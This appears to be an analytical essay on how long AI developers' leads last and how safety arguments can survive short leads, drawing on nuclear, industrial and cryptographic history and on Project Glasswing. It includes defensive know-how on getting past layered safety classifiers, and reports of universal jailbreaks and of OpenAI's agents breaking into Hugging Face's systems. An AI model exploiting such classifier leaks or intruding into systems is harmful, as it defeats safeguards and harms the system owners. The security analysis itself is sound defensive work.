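General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, expected the monopoly to last at least 20 years. He knew more about building atomic bombs than almost anyone, yet his estimate was about five times too long. As late as 1948, he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, technical skill and numbers of scientists to match the American achievement. He seems to have badly underestimated how much Stalin would spend. Shortly after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership had told those working on its atomic project to build a bomb as quickly as possible and "not count the cost".

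The CIA's estimate was closer but still almost four years late. Just weeks before the Soviet test in August 1949, the agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug. In early September, an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the explosion. In a dissertation on atomic intelligence, Houghton asks why the United States failed to track the Soviet project after following the German one so successfully.

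People have also underestimated their leads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says that fear of a German bomb motivated many scientists on the American project, although Germany had no bomb. It also says that belief in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead around 1960, led the United States to rush to build more missiles. Intelligence that contradicted this belief stayed secret for years.

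These mistakes mattered because governments acted on them. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the question of how soon other countries would get the bomb was a crucial driver of policy during the monopoly. A 1946 document published by the State Department warned that American preeminence would wane and urged the government to take all possible action before other countries had atomic weapons, but someone who believed Groves would have felt much less urgency.

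Anthropic made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it overestimated how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos. Leaders may tend to overestimate their leads because they know their own difficulties well but have to guess at their followers' spending, spying and shortcuts. Even if there is no such tendency, overestimating a lead is more dangerous for a safety argument than underestimating it.

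### Could four years have been turned into control?

Some people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the American bomb, favoured a preventive war, and some senior officials proposed striking any country that tried to build nuclear weapons. The Truman administration rejected the idea.

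The case that the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly by force rests on its large industrial advantage. Brow uses an index of national capability that combines a country's shares of the world's steel production, energy use, population and military strength. The United States scored 0.38 at the end of the war, and the Soviet Union scored 0.12 in 1946. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's post, one commenter argues that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly built more while the Soviet Union was still in disarray. It might not have needed to conquer the country, since destroying a few key reactors and laboratories every few years could have preserved the monopoly.

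In early 1947, though, the American stockpile probably had parts for only about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. The bombers meant to carry them were slow compared with the new jet fighters, and the Americans didn't know where many of the Soviet nuclear sites were. The arsenal had grown to about 200 warheads by 1949, according to American Scientist, but by then the monopoly was nearly over.

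A second commenter points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing several cities might not have made it surrender. Its army might have responded by overrunning Western Europe, and the United States would then have had to fight another huge land war to get control of anything.

Ethical, political and normative constraints also kept American leaders from attacking, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. It argues that most leaders wouldn't risk a disarming first strike unless they were certain it would succeed. Threats achieved little. Truman expected great geopolitical benefits from the monopoly, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts, but Stalin regarded the bombing of Japan as an anti-Soviet act and reacted with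 hostility. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb.

The monopoly did help the United States in other ways. Brow credits it with offsetting the much larger Soviet army and giving American leaders the confidence to stay in Europe. The United States might also have delayed the Soviet bomb considerably by attacking in 1949, when it had enough weapons to do serious damage. But it probably could not have taken control of the Soviet Union, and the few years of monopoly were mostly over before it had the arsenal its ambitions required.

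An AI developer wouldn't face the same delay between invention and mass production, because once it has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A four-year lead in AI could therefore be much more useful than four years with a handful of bombs, although its holder would still need people and institutions willing to act on it.

### How quickly do companies copy each other?

Companies that introduced new products faced competition much sooner as the twentieth century progressed. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's commercial introduction and when later competitors began to enter its market fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

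Rivals learn about a new technology faster than they can copy it. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original, on average, and cost about 65% as much. At that rate, an imitator would need more than eight months to copy a model that took a year to develop, which is somewhat longer than open-weight developers now take on most measures.

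Citations give a rough idea of how quickly ideas spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* looks at the age of the work that companies cite. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably overstate the delay, since someone may use an idea long before publishing anything that cites it.

Adoption by whole countries is slower still. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The 45-year average includes poor countries that couldn't afford a technology or had little use for it, so it is almost no help in predicting how soon the first capable rival will appear.

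| Study | What it measured | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | rivals learn how a new product or process works | about 1 year |
| Agarwal and Gort | competitors begin to enter a new market, 1967 to 1986 | 3.4 years |
| *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | one firm cites another's science | 3.3 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | a country adopts an invention | 45 years |

A single organisation can adopt a technology much faster than a whole economy because it needs only one decision. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) gives the example of copper sheathing, which protected wooden hulls. The British navy first ordered it for large warships in 1779 and had fitted it to the entire fleet by 1786. Only 3% of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it that year, and 18% had it by 1816. An intelligence agency that decides to use AI for hacking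 will probably behave more like the navy than the merchants.

Companies also spread their own technology on purpose. In a passage in KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. AI developers mostly do this by selling access, which also gives rivals outputs to train on.

### Why some technologies are hard to copy

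*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because their growing complexity outweighs the help that imitators get from globalisation and cyber espionage. Its two cases are battleships before the First World War and stealth fighters today. In December 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli don't think China had matched the F-22's performance.

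A modern fighter depends on thousands of parts that must work together under extreme conditions. An engineer can learn the shape of an engine's turbine blade from blueprints, but not everything its makers have learned from years of failures. Tacit skill also protected the older secrets. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought copies of British spinning machines but couldn't get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, left for America in 1789 despite a British law against the emigration of skilled textile workers. He rebuilt the machines for Brown from memory, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

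Porcelain shows how suddenly this protection can fail. Europeans imported Chinese porcelain for centuries without learning how to make it. A team in Saxony succeeded in 1708, about a thousand years after the Chinese first made it. Saxony's ruler kept the method secret at a factory in Meissen, but workers who left helped a rival factory in Vienna make porcelain by 1719, eleven years after the Saxon team's success.

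Training a new frontier model is rather like building a fighter aircraft, since it requires scarce chips, a lot of money and staff who know how to keep a large training run from failing. A finished model is more like a recipe, because its file contains almost everything that the developer's skill produced. Anyone who copies the file gets a model that performs exactly as well on the same hardware, whereas someone who steals a fighter design still has to build a working engine.

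Brow uses a theory from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt. Training a frontier model requires both money and a specialised organisation, but an attacker who rents chips to run a copied model needs little of either, particularly if the model does the skilled work.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that efficiency is improving too fast for training costs, expensive data centres and export controls on chips to preserve America's lead, as optimists tend to argue they will. The price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, a 280-fold drop. This is good evidence that old capabilities quickly become cheap to use, but the leaders benefit from efficiency gains too.

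### Secrets made only of information

Cryptography offers some better comparisons for a technology that fits in a file, because a cipher or a way to break one is only information. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but in 1977 three researchers at MIT who didn't know about Cocks's work invented essentially the same method, which became RSA.

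A monopoly on an attack method lasted longer. IBM's designers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by comparing how pairs of slightly different messages are encrypted. They strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it in about 1990, some 16 years later.

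In both cases the rediscoverers had no hint that the secret existed, and few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s. AI developers, by contrast, announce what their models can do, and thousands of people then try to reproduce it. Sixteen years therefore seems far too high an estimate of how long a method of attacking AI models would stay secret, and even three or four years seems high. Once somebody leaks a finished tool, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue, others can use it without rediscovering the method.

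### Catching up with a moving leader

A follower can match the leader's first version and remain behind for decades. In 1960, eleven years after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union had 354 strategic warheads and the United States had 3,127. Soviet engineers also copied IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, but their first compatible machines arrived in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

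Brow dates the end of the American nuclear advantage to 1949 because even a small Soviet arsenal made an attack far more dangerous. Similarly, outsiders who want to break a deployed AI system don't need to match the leader's newest model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a country that trails the AI frontier by six months, shows why a follower might stay a fixed distance behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. Each month, the spread of ideas closes a fraction *δ* of the gap. In a simplified version, where both countries' research proceeds at a constant speed, the gap settles at:

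gap = (leader's monthly progress − follower's own monthly progress) / *δ*

Suppose the leader gains 14 index points a year and the follower would gain 7 from its own research alone. If ideas spreading from the leader close 10% of the gap each month, the follower ends up about 5.8 points behind, which is five months of the leader's progress. If they close 20%, it ends up two and a half months behind. The follower doesn't overtake the leader in either case, but it reaches every capability a few months later.

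This could explain why open-weight models have trailed the leading models by a similar number of months for several years, while both improved enormously. It also makes past monopolies on a single invention an imperfect guide to AI, where a leader has a series of short monopolies.

### What the record leaves out

The table of monopolies covers famous cases, which are unusual. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that most inventions, such as the computer, came from long series of small improvements and didn't change the balance of power much. It also argues that the most consequential races were for particular military technologies in wartime. Countries in such races spend far more on catching up than an ordinary company or criminal group would, so the table probably understates how long a monopoly would last against weaker adversaries.

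The four-year figure also counts only the fastest follower. Germany gave up its attempt to build an atomic bomb during the war, and Sweden later abandoned its own programme. An average over every country that tried would be much longer, and would have to include those that never succeeded. However, the fastest follower is the right one to count for a developer who needs to keep out every attacker.

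The studies of companies have a similar problem. Agarwal and Gort chose major innovations, which are usually products that many firms want to make. The maker of a less attractive product might keep the market to itself for much longer. Some secrets were kept so well that nobody can date their end. The Byzantine Empire guarded the composition of Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that historians still don't know what was in it.

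Secret successes make recorded leads look longer than they were. GCHQ revealed Cocks's discovery only in 1997, so for two decades histories of encryption would have named the wrong inventors. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer's role as a Soviet spy in the atomic project stayed hidden for 70 years. Researchers who study military technology face this problem all the time. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) notes that governments often keep the results of defence research secret.

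This bias is likely to be worst for technologies that people can copy as files, such as a model's weights, because a country can copy them without leaving any visible sign. Testing an atomic bomb, by contrast, releases radioactive material that rivals can detect. The United States detected the first Soviet test this way within days in 1949.

### The range for a technology that can be copied as a file

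The historical record supports a lead of a few days to about four years. Where a developer falls in that range depends mainly on whether the file stays secret. If outsiders get the file, copying it takes hours, and the remaining lead is the time they need to put it to use. For EternalBlue, that was at most four weeks.

If outsiders have to rebuild the technology, the best comparisons suggest a lead of between four months, as with the satellite, and about four years, as with the atomic bomb and Cocks's cipher. The lower part of this range seems more realistic for AI, because followers know what the leaders have achieved, can learn from their products and, unlike the builders of the bomb, don't have to produce plutonium. Open-weight developers have recently taken about three to seven months to catch up on most measures. A four-year lead would require rivals to be much slower than they have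 been so far, and a lead of ten years or more has no good precedent among technologies that capable rivals knew about and badly wanted.

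## What can be done when the lead is shorter than the argument needs?

A developer whose lead is too short can slow outsiders down, make its system harder to break, or replace the system sooner. The required lead is the holding time minus the time the frontier takes to rise by the margin, so each month gained in any of these ways reduces the shortfall by a month. If these measures don't gain enough time, the developer can keep the system out of use, or states can change the conditions under which everyone develops AI.

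### Keeping outsiders further behind

Better security for model weights preserves a lead but doesn't lengthen it. An outsider who would have needed six months to train a comparable model can have one within hours by stealing the weights. A safety argument that needs the lead to last a year is therefore no more certain than the claim that nobody will steal the weights during that year. Improving security is also expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives an idea of how much one company had to repair.

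Limits on distillation seem to gain little time. In June, Axios reported that researchers at the firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was about five months behind Mythos Preview, which Z.ai had little chance to distill. This is only one comparison, and Z.ai may have learned from other Claude models for both GLM versions. Still, it suggests that keeping rivals from using the best model gains a month or two at most. The limits also burden honest customers, who face identity checks and can't see the model's reasoning.

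Secrecy can gain a few months, as it did for Anthropic with Mythos, but it also keeps outside defenders from preparing. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights gained only two weeks.

Nobody has measured how many months American export controls on chips have added to the country's AI lead. If outsiders could make up for missing chips only with better algorithms, halving their computing power should set them back about eight months. But Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5 much faster than this estimate implies, so the real effect is probably smaller. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the whole American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

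The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that, as open-weight models improve, it matters less whether adversaries can ever get computing power and more whether deployed systems can withstand misuse. That seems right for criminals, who can rent the few chips they need, but it is less convincing for a rival state that wants to train the next frontier model.

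### Pursuing a lead can speed up a race

If one developer tries to extend its lead, its rivals may take more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everybody suffers a disaster.

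The teams also dislike losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between them. Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It has no reason to do so as long as *s* − *Δ* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

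*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.4. Extra competitors increase the risk by narrowing the gap between the top two teams. If capabilities are random and evenly spread, going from two teams to five halves that gap on average.

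The model supports both sides of the argument about leads. A developer that already has a long lead can be careful. But the model treats capabilities as fixed, and a developer's attempt to gain a lead may make its rivals invest more. If they match it, *Δ* stays the same and everybody reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time for safety research. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. A developer that only needs to keep attackers from breaking one product for a few months has much less reason to race.

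In the model, the danger also rises when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. This counts in favour of secrecy, but the model includes nobody outside the teams who could use the information to check their work.

### Making the system harder to break

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy had captured everything except the key. A developer can apply the same principle by keeping secret only what it can quickly replace. It can change a password in minutes, but if its safety argument depends on outsiders not knowing how it trained a classifier, one departing employee who reveals the method can invalidate the argument for months. Limits on what an AI agent is allowed to do are useful partly because they still work when the attacker knows what they are.

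Layered safeguards help most when an attacker can't tell which one stopped an attempt. Suppose three classifiers each miss one attack in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker guessing blindly would need about a billion attempts to get past all three. If the system reveals which classifier stopped each attempt, and the attacker can work on one without losing progress on the others, about 3,000 attempts are enough. Networks that encrypted 14-character passwords in two halves had the same weakness, because an attacker could guess each half separately. A developer should therefore give the same refusal whichever layer stops an attempt, and count suspicious attempts across accounts.

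The developer can also give fewer people access to the dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Claude Opus 5.5's results on 50 hacking tasks at different levels of access.

| Access | Tasks that the safeguards blocked |
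|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50, all on the first prompt |
| Defensive work | 46 |
| Authorised attack testing | 0 |

At the last of these levels, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Ordinary customers therefore face strong restrictions, but the safety argument for the testing teams depends almost entirely on the vetting and how well those teams protect their accounts.

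When the vulnerable system is the world's software, organisations can gain time without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs, because these help even when a fix arrives late. This advice is not new, and organisations that have neglected it gain more time by adopting it.

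### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tested restricted release on a large scale with Project Glasswing. On April 7, 2026, it gave a group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It explained in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

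Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

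The Hacker News reports that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found through the project between April and July. The count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. Public disclosures also rose. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

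Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On May 22, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). EconoTimes reports that by late November, the company had counted 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and confirmed patches for 629. The patched share had risen from 6% to only 12%.

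Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster. In three weeks, users of a separate Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. The open-source projects therefore weren't held back by a lack of access to the best model, and more people to write and check patches would have helped them more than a longer head start.

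Critics doubt that the project achieved much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2 but only 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic.

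KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The low number of exploited flaws is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the flaws were harmless or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, which was the project's purpose.

More worryingly, the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to over 1,600 in the same two months, by VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws first. If so, attackers may have found some of them too.

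The head start lasted less than five months, from April 7 until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox in that time, but GLM-5.3 could still break into every version that Epoch AI tested in the autumn, so even that many repairs may give defenders little protection.

Those attacks started from published fixes, so Mozilla's continuing repairs gave the attacker useful information. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, delivering them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. By software industry convention, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter period puts pressure on slow developers but exposes their users if the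 patch isn't ready.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner thinks the alternative, trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading, would fail because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that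 real nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

The buffer, the time available to prepare before a capability spreads, can be lengthened by starting it earlier or ending it later. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while and releasing open-weight versions later. Forecasters can bring its start forward by recognising sooner which capability is coming. Anthropic had Mythos by about December 2025, so warning its partners then might have nearly doubled their time to prepare. Toner's examples of preparation, many of which don't involve AI, include training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad antivirals, and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

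In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. Toner also supports temporary restrictions, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. These sources differ mainly over how long restrictions could work.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and several threats could arrive together. The approach is also meant to address human misuse, and Toner has much less confidence in it against AI systems that try to take control. A buffer is only useful if it lasts longer than people need to prepare, and five months wasn't long enough for the software maintainers.

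### Holding a system back

A developer can avoid attacks through customer accounts by not releasing the system, but its staff can still use it and outsiders can still try to steal the weights. An article in Lawfare warns that government review focused on releases misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use internally. It also criticises review under unclear rules, which could make good relations with officials matter as much as safety.

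Waiting also doesn't make a system safer by itself. Outsiders' attack tools improve as the frontier advances, so the system's margin shrinks unless the developer improves its safeguards faster. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was at least meant to let it do that.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind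 described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from another. That can be true, but it changes the developer's safety argument from "our system won't cause serious harm" to "our system won't add much to the harm that others make possible." Each developer could use this reasoning in turn, and together they could end up with far weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen alone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals limits this weakening only if OpenAI can measure how good their safeguards are.

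### Agreements and the threat of sabotage

An agreement between developers or states could slow frontier development for everybody, or bar its members from attacking one another. The usual objection is that somebody will cheat, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that agreements can matter even when a party violates them. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, yet the treaty made such work so disreputable that scientists couldn't admit to doing it, and only Syria had recently claimed to have such weapons. This argument is weaker for AI because the same model can write software and attack it, so a developer doesn't need to hide that it is building one.

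States could also deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Each state expects this, so none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already deter each other this way, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also propose measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

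Nuclear deterrence is clearer in that everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a rival would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether an AI project was about to become decisive. The rival might strike too early or too late, and a strike might gain little if the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere. To reduce the risk of misjudgment, the proposal calls for states to make their red lines and likely responses clear in advance and let rivals see enough to be reassured. It would still be dangerous to rely on everybody interpreting the same evidence the same way.

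MAIM would do little for an ordinary safety argument. It is meant to stop one state from dominating the others, and it gives capable states a reason to break into AI projects. It might slow the frontier, which would make a positive margin last longer. But if a developer made its data centre impossible to hack, missiles could be its rivals' only remaining means of sabotage.

### Should access be wide or restricted?

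Restricted access gives a few companies and governments abilities that nobody else has, and makes their claims hard to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models, and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic replies that describing unpatched flaws would put users at risk, and promises more detail once the patches are widely installed. That is a good reason to delay details of individual flaws, but it doesn't explain why outsiders should accept the totals on trust. Independent testers with access, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can only partly verify Anthropic's claims.

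Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access would favour defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before release. They also have more to gain, since skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI. Saxe expects serious attackers to use modified open-weight models rather than closed models, where the developer can watch and block them, so restricting closed models would mostly deprive defenders.

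Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he argues, much of the democratic world's computing could come to depend on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, some of which would run commands directly on important servers. He considers this a greater danger than the extra help attackers would get from stronger open models. Stopping the spread of these capabilities would in any case require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

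His case for monitored access to closed models is strong. The case for open weights is harder to accept, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but notes that the developers can still repair these models. Defenders do use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive said that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but a critic in the same article called this claim overstated.

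Much depends on how fast each side adopts the tools, as Saxe says. Project Glasswing is evidence against him here, because many defenders had more findings than they could handle. A volunteer maintainer has to deal with the whole list, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Saxe wrote in July 2026, before GLM-5.3, that AI had so far mostly improved attackers' existing methods and hadn't caused a crisis.

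Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, re-examined a similar position in October. A few weeks earlier he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He argued that this would have sped up an existing rise in security incidents. After the wave of software flaws that some people called "Black October", he largely stood by his argument, but conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

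Lambert's evidence doesn't settle what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos and other models to fix flaws. So the lack of a disaster may show that the restricted release at least partly worked, not that it was unnecessary. The strain on security teams in October suggests they needed the time.

### Closing a six-month shortfall

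Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, close to the lag that Barry measured for hacking, but its safety argument requires a twelve-month lead. The system has a margin of zero and must hold for a year, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. The table shows what each option would have to achieve if the developer used only that option.

| Option | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Lengthen the lead | keep outsiders 12 months behind the frontier |
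| Raise the margin | withstand attackers 7 points above the frontier at deployment |
| Replace the system sooner | install a new one, also with a margin of zero, after 6 months |
| Prepare society | make the possible harm preventable within 6 months |
| Hold back for three months | make the system withstand attackers 10.5 points more capable than before |
| Slow AI progress by agreement | halve the frontier's speed while outsiders stay 7 points behind |

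Replacing the system after six months looks like the most realistic option for a company that runs its model online, since developers already release new models more often than that. Doubling the lead looks the least realistic, because even the longest lags on private benchmarks are 8 to 10 months, and secrecy and limits on distillation would add a few months at most. An agreement would need to bind the followers as well as the leader, because otherwise they would close the 7-point gap while the leader waited.

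Raising the margin by 7 points would be difficult against attackers limited by skill, but may be easier against those limited by money. To delay these attackers by six months, a developer must make an attack 3.2 times as expensive if its cost falls tenfold a year, or 6.3 times as expensive if it falls fortyfold. The 40-fold increase in expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute measured between two systems would be more than enough in both cases, provided attackers don't find a cheaper method.

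The developer could also combine smaller improvements. If it extended its lead by one month, added 2.3 points of margin and replaced the system after nine months, outsiders would trail by seven months, which is exactly the lead the system would need.

The best option depends on what causes the shortfall. A system with a margin of −7 points that must hold for only six months also requires a twelve-month lead, but replacing it every month would still leave the developer a month short. This developer has to improve the safeguards or keep the system out of outsiders' reach. If somebody steals the frontier model itself, the available lead in the first example falls to zero. The system would then need a margin of 14 points to last the year, or more if the thief learned anything useful from the weights.
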